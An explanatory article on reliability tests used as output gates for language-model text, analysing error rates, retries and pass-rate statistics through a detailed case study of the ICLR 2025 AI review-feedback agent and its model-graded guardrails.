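# Reliability tests as output guardrails for language-model systems: pass rates, retries and the cost of rejecting outputs

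## What reliability tests check and how they decide what gets posted

A reliability test automatically checks whether a text written by a language model has one stated property, and the text either passes or fails. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text that is sometimes wrong, irrelevant or badly formatted, and they may answer the same request differently each time. People who use them to write thousands of messages cannot read each one before it goes out, so some use an output gate, a rule that posts an output only if it passes the required tests. Engineers often call this kind of filter a guardrail.

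Suppose a user of an email assistant highlights a draft and asks for a more concise version. The model writes one, and before the user sees it, the system checks that it is shorter than the draft and keeps all the important information. If it passes both checks, it appears on the screen. If it leaves out the date of a meeting, for example, it should fail. Under a retry-once policy, the system then generates one new version and tests that. If the new version also fails, the system withholds it. A text withheld because every allowed attempt failed is called an unposted output. The user gets a fallback instead, which can be nothing at all, a fixed message ("could not shorten this draft") or a human's work.

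### From unit tests to tests of properties

Software engineers have tested the components of large programs separately since the 1950s, and by 1964 programmers on Project Mercury, the first American crewed spaceflight programme, were running "unit tests". A unit test calls one piece of code with a known input and compares the result with the value the programmer expects. For example, a function that adds two numbers must return 3 when given 1 and 2. But a request to shorten an email has no single expected value, because many different texts would be acceptable.

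Ribeiro and Lundberg (2023), in the essay *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, proposed that when nobody can write down the one right answer, a developer can still write down properties that every right answer must have. The idea comes from property-based testing in software, and an earlier project called CheckList had already applied it to language programs. Their example is an email assistant built on ChatGPT, which they tried on 60 emails, half written by ChatGPT and half from the archive of the energy company Enron. When asked to shorten emails, the tool almost always did, but 8.3% of the shortened versions lost important information. When asked to decline an email politely, it failed the politeness test 53.3% of the time, mostly because ChatGPT had not followed the instruction to write a reply.

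Ribeiro and Lundberg wrote for developers who test a prompt for weaknesses before release, whereas a gate runs the same kind of test on every live output. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) cites their essay as the inspiration for the tests that screened AI feedback to peer reviewers at ICLR 2025.

For tests used in development, Ribeiro and Lundberg consider a false alarm worse than a missed violation, because a miss only makes the testing less thorough, while false alarms lead developers to ignore the test's failures. When the test is a gate on live output, a missed violation reaches a reader. A false alarm leads to another attempt or, if the attempts have run out, the loss of a good text. Someone building a gate may therefore want a stricter test than a developer hunting for bugs would. How much stricter depends on how harmful a bad message is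 and what the fallback is.

### Rule-based and model-graded tests

A rule-based test is ordinary code that may check a format, look for a pattern or run a program that the model has written. To check whether the new email is shorter, the system compares the lengths of the two emails. Comparing lengths cannot show whether the new email still contains everything important, so Ribeiro and Lundberg checked this with a model-graded test, in which the system asks a language model whether the output has a given property. They used a yes-or-no question to ChatGPT, the same model that had written the text.

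Rules are fast and cheap to run, and they give the same result every time. But they can reject a valid answer if it takes a form the programmer did not foresee, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in mathematics, using three popular programs that compare a model's final answer with an answer key. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct. But they also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because rules of this kind often fail to match equivalent answers such as "180 minutes" and "3 hours". They rejected a larger share of correct answers when the models answering the questions were stronger.

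An exact rule can also check too little. Running a program on a set of examples shows only that it works on those examples. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report a case of this in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training language models. When researchers expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9% because the original tests had let wrong programs through.

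Model-graded tests can check properties that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as whether a reply is polite or two texts mean the same thing. They cost more to run, their verdicts can vary between runs, and someone has to compare those verdicts with human judgments before relying on them. Ribeiro and Lundberg defend having a model judge its own work by arguing that judging is often easier than writing. Writing involves planning a text and satisfying every requirement at once, while judging involves checking a finished text for one property.

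That argument is plausible for emails but weaker where the checker has to work something out to reach a verdict. On one set of mathematics problems, according to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another model, trained to score answers, erred towards rejection, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones. The errors of each test therefore have to be measured, because, as Gupta and Joshi conclude, their direction depends more on what the checker tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model.

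### Four outcomes, and why a pass rate is not an accuracy

An output is good or bad, and it passes or fails. That gives four outcomes, two of them errors. A false accept is a bad output that passes, and a false reject is a good output that fails. (Papers on code verifiers call a false accept a "false positive", whereas Ribeiro and Lundberg use that phrase for a false alarm, which is the opposite mistake.)

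Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, 900 of them good, and the test passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 855 | 45 (false rejects) | 900 |
| Bad outputs | 20 (false accepts) | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The first-attempt pass rate, the share of inputs whose first output passes all tests, is 87.5%. It differs from both the share of outputs that are good (90%) and the share of posted outputs that are good. Of the 875 outputs that pass, 20 (2.3%) are bad. Of the 125 that are rejected, 45 (36%) are good.

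The pass rate mixes the quality of the model with the errors of the test:

pass rate = (share good × pass rate of good outputs) + (share bad × pass rate of bad outputs)

If 90% of outputs are good, and the test passes 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, the overall pass rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reverse this calculation to recover the true share of good outputs, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening and similar tests. The correction subtracts the pass rate of bad outputs from the overall pass rate, then divides by the difference between the pass rates of good and bad outputs: (0.875 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.90.

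With these error rates, the pass rate equals the true share of good outputs only when that share is 80%. The pass rate understates quality above that point and overstates it below. Suppose the model deteriorates until only 500 of its 1,000 outputs are good, and the test stays the same. Now 475 good outputs and 100 bad ones pass. The pass rate is 57.5%, and bad outputs make up 17.4% of what readers see, up from 2.3%. The share of bad outputs among those posted therefore depends on the quality of the model's outputs as well as the test's error rates.

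The correction works only if the two error rates are known, and those have to come from test cases, which are example outputs that a person has already labelled with the right verdict. In one scenario from Lee and colleagues, a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and 30% of all answers pass. Estimating the true accuracy to within an interval narrower than ten percentage points then takes about 200 test cases. A handful of test cases can expose a broken test, but that is too few to tell whether a test accepts 5% or 20% of bad outputs.

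A high pass rate is also easy to get, since a judge that accepts everything yields 100% whatever the model writes. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe something close to this in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, which they studied using a Singapore coffee brand. The gate passed every conversation in one batch of 100 tests, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded condition. A model judge also read the conversations and recorded a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220, but the gate did not use its notes.

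In other cases the gate does consult the judge, but the judge is lenient. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, both write and judge plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. A conventional program that checks such plans exactly determined which were valid. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reports that GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones. A gate built on those verdicts would have a pass rate of 92%, and 41% of the plans it let through would be invalid. As Samani and Atkeson point out, 100 checks would have stopped seven bad plans and one good one, so the check is worth running only if avoiding the seven bad plans outweighs running 100 checks and losing one good plan.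 The same comparison applies to the better judges that have appeared since 2023.

Most gates require an output to pass several tests, so false rejects add up. If four tests each pass 95% of good outputs and err independently, only about 81% of good outputs pass all four. Adding a test for a new fault catches more bad outputs but also rejects more good ones.

Engineering cannot always eliminate both kinds of error, even in principle. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves that if a model can produce every finite string, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on all false statements of arithmetic or on all programs that would ever perform some harmful action.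 The theorem does not show how often errors occur in use, and it does not apply to outputs with a fixed maximum length.

### What a retry adds if attempts are independent

Retrying raises the final pass rate, the share of inputs for which some output passes within the allowed attempts. Let p be the chance that one attempt passes. If that chance is the same for every input and does not depend on how the previous attempt went, both attempts fail with probability (1 − p)², and the final pass rate under a retry-once policy is

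1 − (1 − p)²

With p = 0.875, this comes to 98.4%. About 16 of 1,000 inputs end with nothing posted, compared with 125 without retries. Anthropic describes a more general measure, pass@k, which is the likelihood of at least one correct solution in k attempts. A gate's pass rate can't be used in the same way, because an accepted output isn't necessarily correct.

Retries don't lower the share of posted outputs that are bad. In the example, retrying the 125 rejected inputs adds about 109 posted outputs, two or three of them bad, so the bad share stays at 2.3%. The 20 bad outputs that passed at the first attempt have already been posted, since the system retries only after a failure.

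There are reasons to doubt that retries fail independently. Tasks differ in difficulty, so inputs that fail once are more likely than others to fail again. The test can also repeat a mistake. If a checker cannot read answers given in minutes and the model keeps answering in minutes, the checker will reject a correct answer each time. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among failures across eight responses to the same prompt, but add that shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a developer sets the model to be deterministic, as Valmeekam and colleagues did with GPT-4, retrying an unchanged prompt produces the same text.

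A team that logs its retries can test the independence assumption by comparing the pass rates of first and second attempts. If the assumption holds, the two rates should match, and 87.5% of the retried inputs in the example would pass. If only half of them passed, the final pass rate would be 93.8%, and about 62 inputs in 1,000 would end without a posted output, four times as many as the formula predicts.

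## How ICLR 2025 built and validated its tests of AI feedback

In autumn 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, used an output gate to screen a language model's feedback before it reached peer reviewers. These are the researchers who assess submitted papers and whose reviews the conference uses to decide which to accept. Submissions rose by 47% in 2024 and by another 61% in 2025, and the quality of reviews suffered. The conference responded with an AI agent, which Zou announced in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, to read reviews and suggest improvements to the reviewers.

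The agent looked for comments that were vague, asked for something already in the paper, or were unprofessional. If a reviewer wrote only that the text needed polishing, the agent was meant to ask which passages were hard to follow. If a reviewer complained that results were missing when they were in Figure 5, it should point the reviewer there. If a reviewer called the paper embarrassing and its authors unfit for research, it should ask for comments on the work instead.

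The system ran on a random half of the conference's reviews, about an hour after each reviewer submitted. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the advice. Bad advice could waste the reviewer's time or annoy them, but it could change the review only if the reviewer chose to act on it.

### Five model calls before the gate

Thakkar and colleagues, who built the agent, found that one call to a language model was not enough to write good feedback and also format it correctly. They divided the work among five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, which they had chosen over GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in a blind comparison. The calls run in this order:

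1. Two "actors" each read the review and the text of the paper, but not the reviewer's scores. Each writes a list that pairs problematic comments with advice on them. The developers used two actors to get more varied advice.
2. An "aggregator" merges the lists. Where both actors commented on the same passage, it keeps the better advice.
3. A "critic" compares the merged list with the paper and the review. It corrects or deletes wrong advice and removes items that are nitpicking or mere praise.
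4. A "formatter" sets out the remaining pairs under fixed labels and drops any that contain no suggestion.

The system then runs four reliability tests on the finished list. If the list fails, the system repeats all five calls from the beginning, but only once.

The critic performs some checks that a reader might expect the gate to perform. The developers prompt it to make sure that every quotation appears word for word in the paper and to check every factual claim. Unlike the gate, which only accepts or rejects feedback, the critic edits it, so it can delete one faulty item and keep the rest. Its corrections never trigger a retry, and it gives no pass or fail verdicts from which the developers could calculate a failure rate.

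Ordinary code could have checked the quotations by searching the paper for each one. The search would need to allow for some mismatches, because text extracted from a PDF often contains broken words and garbled formulas, but it would catch an altered word that a language model might miss.

### What the four tests check

*Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (Zou and Thakkar, 2025) describes the tests as "LLM-based guardrails", so they are model-graded tests in the sense used here. The preprint by Thakkar and colleagues describes each test in a sentence or two but does not include its prompt.

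One test rejects feedback that only praises the reviewer and so gives them nothing to act on. The developers' example of a failure is "This is a good question that challenges a key assumption of the paper."

Another test rejects advice meant for the paper's authors. In the example, the feedback opens with "To strengthen your paper" and recommends a comparison with older techniques, although its reader is the reviewer. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked several open-weight models for feedback on reviews without giving them examples to follow, and at least 23% of the outputs addressed the authors. That figure is weak evidence of how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes this mistake with ICLR's much longer prompts, but it shows that the test targets a real fault.

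Another test rejects feedback that restates the reviewer's comment. In the developers' example, a reviewer asks for examples or clarification of an unclear phrase, and the agent advises the reviewer to ask for the same thing.

The last test rejects a list in the wrong format, which could result from an error anywhere in the pipeline. The developers give no example, but they instruct the formatter to output only labelled pairs. A list that began with "Here is the formatted feedback" would break that rule.

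The test for restatement is the hardest of the four to apply, as one example in the preprint shows. A reviewer had asked whether certain assumptions were standard and wanted more justification, such as "other papers building based upon similar assumptions". The agent called this an excellent question and advised the reviewer to ask for examples of other works that rely on similar assumptions. It added that the authors could instead compare their assumptions with the usual ones in their field. A strict judge would call this feedback a restatement, but a lenient one would accept it because it adds an alternative. Thakkar and colleagues present it as a typical example of the agent's feedback and don't suggest that it should have failed.

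All four tests check instructions that the developers had already given the agent, because models do not always follow instructions. The developers had told the actors not to praise, address the authors or repeat what the reviewer had written, and had told the formatter how to lay out the list. Many of their other instructions have no test. They asked for one or two sentences of advice per comment, but the item about assumptions has three. A few lines of code could have enforced that limit. The developers also told the agent, in capitals, not to nitpick or annoy reviewers, and no test covers that.

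Thakkar and colleagues do not state whether a test checks each piece of advice separately or the whole list at once. Either way, the system posts or withholds the whole list, so one faulty item can hold back several good ones. The lists that reviewers received had three or four items on average and as many as 17. If a test checked items separately and wrongly rejected 1% of good ones, independently of each other, it would reject about 4% of faultless four-item lists and about 16% of faultless 17-item lists. A test that checks the whole list at once avoids this accumulation, but it may miss a single bad item in a long list.

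### No test checks whether the advice is right

False feedback can meet the stated requirements of all four tests. If the agent wrongly told a reviewer that Table 3 contains the missing results, the message would still address the reviewer, offer more than praise, add something new and have the right format. Yet Thakkar and colleagues write that the feedback had to pass "several rigorous reliability tests" to reduce the risk of hallucination, a language model's invention of facts.

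The generator is designed to prevent invented facts. The developers told the actors to claim that a reviewer had overlooked something only if they were certain, and to quote the passage exactly. The critic then checked the quotations and claims. As a result, according to Thakkar and colleagues, the agent rarely commented on misunderstandings. It probably made fewer false claims, but it must also have failed to flag some real misunderstandings, and the preprint does not estimate how many.

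The agent also sometimes broke the rule about quotations. In one exchange shown in the preprint, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent replied that results for one Llama model appeared in Table 3, but it quoted nothing. The reply was useful, since the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer Llama model and a particular dataset. Still, an instruction in a prompt does not guarantee compliance, and the gate had no test that would have caught the missing quotation.

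A test of factual correctness would have been harder to build than the other four. The checker would need to read the whole paper, find the relevant passage and decide whether it answers the reviewer's concern, which is hardly easier than writing the advice. A simpler test could have required a quotation whenever the agent claimed that the paper already answered a question, and then searched the text for it. This would have caught invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to answer the question.

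### Five test cases and fifty reviews

Thakkar and colleagues wrote up to five test cases for each reliability test and revised the test's prompt until it gave the right result on all of them. They then ran the agent on 50 reviews they had collected from ICLR 2024 that seemed weak in at least one of the three ways, and revised the agent's prompts until its feedback on all 50 passed the tests.

The 100% pass rate on the 50 reviews is little evidence that the tests catch bad feedback, since lenient tests would also have produced it. The developers also read the agent's feedback as they refined it, and they considered the final version good for all 50 reviews. If they were right, the tests accepted 50 good lists, which is some evidence that they do not reject many good ones. But the batch then contained no bad lists, so the preprint's only evidence of how many bad ones would pass is its handful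 of test cases.

Even under ideal conditions, five cases would prove very little. Suppose they are fresh, which means that nobody used them in writing the prompt. If a test gives the wrong verdict with probability e, and its errors are independent, it judges n cases correctly with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 45%, a test would still get five out of five right about once in 20 tries. Statisticians therefore say that five correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives these bounds:

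| Fresh cases, all judged correctly | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

These figures don't separate false accepts from false rejects. A developer needs examples of bad feedback to estimate the false-accept rate and examples of good feedback to estimate the false-reject rate. If three of the five cases were bad and two were good, five correct verdicts would still be consistent with a false-accept rate as high as 63% and a false-reject rate as high as 78%.

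Even the 45% bound does not hold for the ICLR cases, because the developers kept revising until every case came out right. That procedure could only end in a perfect score. If a prompt gives the right verdict 70% of the time, it has a 17% chance of getting all five cases right. If a developer tries ten such prompts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 84%. Real revisions are not random draws, and many of them presumably corrected real faults, but the perfect score still cannot show how large the remaining error rate is. The 5.8% bound does not apply to the 50 reviews either, because the developers had tuned the agent on them.

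A weak test may still let few bad messages through if the agent rarely writes them. If five lists in every 100 addressed the authors and the test missed 45% of those, reviewers would see about two of the five. The published validation doesn't show whether the agent wrote so few faulty lists that the tests hardly mattered, or wrote more and the tests caught most of them.

### Matsubara's criticism

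Yoshitomo Matsubara, a machine-learning researcher, had proposed a similar idea to the organisers of other venues. In *Personal thoughts on a randomized study of LM-based review feedback agent* (2025), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Matsubara objects that the work "doesn't discuss either the quality of each test or error rate". Matsubara also suspects that tuning until the pass rate reached 100% led to overfitting, so the prompts may suit the examples used in development better than new ones.

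The first objection is right about error rates. Thakkar and colleagues wrote test cases to check the quality of each test, but they report no error rate, and the cases they describe could not have produced a useful one.

If the agent's prompts had been overfitted to the 50 reviews, its feedback on new reviews would have failed the tests much more often, but more than 96% of the feedback generated for ICLR 2025 passed. The tests' own prompts could also have been overfitted to their few cases. The high pass rate does not rule this out, because a test that caught only the developers' own examples of bad feedback would pass nearly everything.

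The stakes were low because reviewers knew that a language model had written the advice and could ignore it. A conference can reasonably accept weaker evidence that such tests work than a hospital would for tests of medical advice. But Matsubara was writing for organisers who might adopt the system elsewhere, and they would need error rates to judge whether the tests suited their own use.

Matsubara extends the criticism to the agent's judgment that a review needed no advice. The system posted nothing on such reviews, and Thakkar and colleagues describe them as well written but do not report that a person checked this. The four reliability tests could not have caught a mistake here, because they examine only advice that the agent has produced. People also find this judgment difficult. When Purkayastha and colleagues had doctoral students label faults in reviews, the students' agreement on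 which faults were present was only 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The post's other main complaint is that the study reports nothing from the reviewers, authors and organisers who experienced the system. Two researchers did compare original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But all 100 came from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the advice they received, so the comparison cannot show how good the posted feedback was on average.

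For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR 2025 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. Fourteen of the 51 (27.5%) agreed that the AI had provided inappropriate feedback. On average, respondents found the advice slightly more relevant than not, but several called it generic. One had proposed an extra experiment and explained why it was needed, but the agent advised asking the authors why they had not done it. Another complained that the agent had missed an action the review already suggested.

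All of this feedback had passed the four tests. Some of it resembles the restatements that the tests were supposed to stop, but none of the tests checks for failure to understand a review. The missing error rate can't be calculated from the survey. The respondents were volunteers and probably more engaged than most reviewers, since 57% reported revising a review. They also rated the feedback as a whole, and each may have seen many items. If each had seen ten, and only 3% of items were inappropriate, more than a quarter of respondents would have seen at least one inappropriate item.

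### A grader with measured errors

The same team validated another model-graded check much more thoroughly. After the review period, they measured how much of the advice reviewers had followed by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the original review, the revised review and one piece of advice, and asking whether the reviewer had incorporated it. An appendix to the preprint reports a check of Claude's answers against human labels, although Matsubara criticised this step too for lacking any discussion of accuracy.

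Thakkar and colleagues labelled 222 pieces of advice by hand, taken from 63 randomly chosen reviews that had been revised. Their counts give the following table:

| | Model: followed | Model: not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: followed | 130 | 2 | 132 |
| Human label: not followed | 13 | 77 | 90 |
| Total | 143 | 79 | 222 |

They report an accuracy of 92%, although these counts give 93%. They also report a false-positive rate of 5.9%, which is 13 divided by all 222 items. The usual false-accept rate would divide 13 by only the 90 items that reviewers had not followed, according to the human labels, which gives 14.4%. The false-reject rate is likewise 2 out of 132, or 1.5%, instead of the reported 0.9%.

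The team rechecked the 15 items on which the person and the model disagreed, and decided that the model had been right on ten. In the other five, the reviewer had arguably followed the advice in part. With the labels corrected, the model wrongly accepted five of 84 items, or 6%. This corrected rate may be too low, because the team describes rechecking only the disagreements, which would not reveal any mistakes that the person and the model shared on the other 207 items.

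Despite these problems, readers can use the check to correct the main result. The model classified 12,222 of the 18,322 pieces of advice in the revised reviews, or 67%, as followed by reviewers. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates a true share from a pass rate and two error rates, lowers this to 62% with the original labels and 65% with the corrected ones. The number followed falls modestly, to roughly 11,400 or 11,800, so the finding still holds.

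Applying that correction to the gate's pass rate requires error rates for its tests, which the team could have measured without extraordinary effort. To show with 95% confidence that a test's false-accept and false-reject rates were each at most 5%, the team would have needed 59 fresh examples of bad feedback and 59 of good feedback, with every verdict correct. That is 118 labels for one test, about half as many as the team produced to check the model that measured uptake.

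## What ICLR 2025's single retry and unposted feedback cost

When ICLR's system reran its pipeline after a failed test, the second run received no information about why the first had failed. If the second list of feedback also failed, the system posted nothing. The reviewer then saw the same thing as reviewers whose reviews needed no advice or were in the half that got no feedback.

The retry delayed no one, because a run took only about a minute and the system already waited an hour after each review was submitted so that reviewers could fix typos.

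### What the percentages are percentages of

Reviewers submitted 44,831 reviews, and the team randomly selected 22,467 of them for feedback. The counts in the preprint by Thakkar and colleagues divide the selected reviews as follows:

| What happened | Reviews | Share of selected |
|---|---|---|
| System posted feedback | 18,946 | 84.3% |
| Agent judged that the review needed none | 2,692 | 12.0% |
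| Feedback failed the tests twice | 829 | 3.7% |
| Total | 22,467 | 100% |

The preprint says that over 96% of the generated feedback passed the tests, which fits these counts only if the denominator is all 22,467 selected reviews. The 829 failures are then 3.7%, which leaves 96.3%. But this counts the 2,692 reviews that needed no advice as passes. The final pass rate is 95.8%, the share of the other 19,775 reviews for which a list of advice passed within two attempts.

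The difference of half a percentage point hardly matters here, but it could be much larger in another system. If the agent had found nothing to improve in half of the selected reviews, and 829 lists had still failed twice, the first method would still give 96.3%, but the final pass rate would be 92.6%.

Of the selected reviews, 3,521 (15.7%) received no feedback. Thakkar and colleagues write that the share was less than 8%, but 3,521 is 7.9% of all 44,831 reviews, including the half that the team never selected. A figure caption in the preprint has the same error, giving the 18,946 reviews with feedback as 42.3% of those selected, when they were 84.3%.

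The same confusion appears in later work. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed the reviewers, summarise the trial as covering more than 20,000 reviews, of which 43% received suggestions. A reader who multiplied these figures would conclude that fewer than 10,000 reviews got feedback, about half the real number.

### How often the first attempt failed

The preprint does not report how many lists failed at the first attempt, so nobody can tell from it how much the retry helped. The number that failed twice does set limits, however. Let f be the chance that feedback on a given review fails in any one run. It may be high for some reviews and low for others. The share of reviews that fail twice is the average of f², and

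average of f² = (average of f)² + variance of f

The left-hand side is 829 / 19,775, or 4.2%. A variance cannot be negative, so the average of f is at most the square root of 4.2%, or about 20%. It reaches that limit if every review is equally likely to fail and the two attempts are independent. The lower limit is 4.2%, which is the first-attempt failure rate if the same 829 reviews always fail and the others never do. Both limits assume that a rerun never led the agent to decide that the review needed no advice.

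| First-attempt failure rate | Reviews rerun | Reruns that passed | Cost of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 829 | 0 | $415 |
| 10% | about 1,980 | about 1,150 | $990 |
| 20.5% | about 4,050 | about 3,220 | $2,025 |

At the team's figure of around 50 cents per review, the first runs cost about $11,200, and the retry added between 4% and 18% to that. The retry also took between 14 and 67 hours of running time, spread over four weeks. It gave the conference between zero and 3,220 extra lists.

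A reader might take "over 96%" as the first-attempt pass rate, because it comes directly after the description of the retry. Then at most 898 of the 22,467 reviews (under 4%) failed at first. Since 829 failed again, at most 69 would have passed on the retry, which is possible but would make the retry almost useless.

A third attempt would have cost about $415, so the team could have afforded to go beyond two. It would have produced about 660 more passing lists if attempts were independent, and none if the same reviews always failed. It would also have given the agent another chance to write a bad list that passes the tests, which matters most on reviews where the agent keeps writing bad lists. The best available guide to whether a third attempt was worth running is how second attempts fared, which the team could check in the system's logs.

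### What withholding 829 lists cost

Chen and colleagues reproduce a three-item email that one reviewer received, which gives an idea of what the other 829 missed. The reviewer had doubted that the paper suited ICLR, and the agent asked which aspects didn't fit the conference's focus. The reviewer had complained that the paper ignored certain earlier studies, and the agent asked which parts of those studies mattered most. The reviewer had also wanted tests on a more popular family of language models. The agent called this helpful and proposed asking the authors why they had chosen the family they used.

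Reviewers who received feedback updated 26.6% of their reviews. In the control group, the half that the team did not select for feedback, reviewers updated 9.4%. The difference is about 17 percentage points, so if the 829 withheld lists were as good as the posted ones, posting them would have led to about 140 more updates, on top of the 5,031 reviews that reviewers updated after receiving feedback.

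The agent posted 69,836 suggestions, an average of 3.7 per list, and Thakkar and colleagues counted 12,222 that reviewers followed. At the same rates, the withheld lists contained about 3,060 suggestions, and reviewers would have followed about 535 of them. The subject of the suggestions would have made little difference. The team sorted them into five groups, such as requests to clarify a point about methods or about figures, and found that reviewers followed between 14% and 18% of each group.

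The true loss was probably smaller than 140 updates. Two failures in a row suggest that the agent had trouble with those reviews, and some of the withheld lists must have been as poor as the tests indicated. If half of them were useless, the loss falls to about 70 updates, and the gate spared several hundred reviewers a pointless message. The 17-point figure may also be too high, because it compares reviews that the agent flagged as needing work with control reviews of every quality. If reviewers seldom revise a review that is already good, the weaker control reviews had an update rate above 9.4%, and the feedback added less than 17 points.

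An update also isn't always an improvement. The team counted any change of more than about five characters as an update, using a threshold on edit distance, which measures how many small edits it takes to turn one text into another.

The preprint does not break down the 829 failures by test or report that anyone read them. Reading a random 100 would have taken between an afternoon and a few days. It would have shown, to within about ten percentage points, what share of the rejected feedback was good, and replaced most of the guesswork above.

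### One bad item can sink a whole list

Because the gate withheld whole lists, it could block many more good items than bad ones. If each of the 829 lists had contained exactly one bad item, the gate would have withheld about 2,230 good items along with the 829 bad ones, so nearly three-quarters of the withheld items would have been good.

Rejecting a whole list for one bad item also makes an agent look less reliable than it is. If 6% of items were bad, independently of each other, about 20% of average-length lists would contain at least one bad item. So even the highest possible first-attempt failure rate could come from an agent that gets 94% of its items right.

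The system could have deleted the failing item and posted the rest, as the critic did earlier in the pipeline. The shorter list would probably have worked almost as well. Reviewers who updated their reviews had received 3.6 items on average, and those who did not had received 3.7, so there is no sign that longer lists prompted more updates. Deleting items would not have helped if the list had only one item or if the format of the whole list was wrong, though a few lines of code might have repaired the format.

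### Why unposted feedback stays in the trial

When the team compared the two halves of the trial, it counted all 22,467 reviews selected for feedback as treated, including the 3,521 that got none. This is an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares groups as they were randomly assigned, whether or not every member received the treatment.

The team counted a review as treated even when its reviewer saw no feedback, because it could not remove the matching reviews from the control half. Random selection made the two halves alike on average, so the control half also contains well-written reviews and reviews on which the agent would have failed twice, but nobody ran the agent on the control reviews to identify them. Removing such reviews from the treated half alone would mean comparing reviews with known faults to reviews of every kind.

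Dropping well-written reviews from only the treated half could make useless feedback appear to work. As a made-up example, suppose the feedback had no effect, and reviewers updated 2% of well-written reviews and 10.4% of the rest. If 12% of reviews were well written, both halves would have an update rate of 9.4%. Dropping the well-written reviews from the treated half would raise its rate to 10.4%.

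The comparison of 26.6% with 9.4% has this flaw because the 26.6% covers only reviews that received feedback. The preprint gives no update rate for the 3,521 selected reviews that did not receive it. If reviewers updated none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 points above the control group's. The feedback clearly led reviewers to make changes, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

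Researchers may drop cases from a randomised trial if the treatment could not have influenced which ones they drop. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this in a trial that gave authors AI feedback on their arXiv preprints. The trial randomised 34,340 papers but excluded 3,320 from both groups because their authors posted new versions before the feedback went out. This was fair because no author had seen any feedback by then.

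An intent-to-treat comparison dilutes the measured effect because it includes selected reviews that received no feedback. Selected ICLR reviews grew by 21 words on average and control reviews by 7, a difference of 14. If selection had no effect on reviewers who got no feedback, the effect on those who did was 14 words divided by the share who received it. With the correct share of 84.3%, that is about 17 words. The preprint's figure of 7.9% without feedback would give about 15. The gate caused less than a quarter of this dilution, since the agent had rated most of the reviews without feedback good enough already.

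The team could have avoided the problem by also running the agent on the control reviews, without posting the feedback. It could then have compared the reviews that got feedback with control reviews that would have got it, and seen what happened to the twice-failed reviews in both groups. This would have added about $11,200, roughly doubling the cost of the experiment.

### What else the trial found

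The effects on the later discussion were small. Rebuttals averaged 855 words for selected reviews and 807 for control reviews, and reviewers' replies averaged 116 words for selected reviews and 110 for controls. Selection did not change reviewers' average scores. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zou and Thakkar consider this consistent with the agent's purpose, which was to improve the discussion and not to argue for or against papers.

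Reviews updated after feedback grew by 80 words, but this figure overstates the effect of feedback. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update their reviews, even in the control group, and Thakkar and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been more engaged from the start.

They also suggest that authors wrote longer rebuttals because the reviews had become clearer, but that can explain only part of the 48-word difference in average length. Reviewers updated about 22% of the selected reviews, and rebuttals to those were 89 words longer than in the control group, which adds about 20 words to the overall average. Rebuttals were also longer, at 840 words, when the reviewer had received feedback but did not change the review, although authors could not see the feedback. This may be because the team assigned feedback by paper. About two-thirds of the selected reviews were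 of papers for which the team had selected every review, so one improved review may have led authors to write more to all their reviewers.

### Later systems rarely publish their failures

The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, had a language model write complete reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote one for each of 22,977 papers, to appear beside the human reviews. A second model, o4-mini, then checked the reviews for problems such as offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and the names of anonymous authors. The team inspected every review it flagged.

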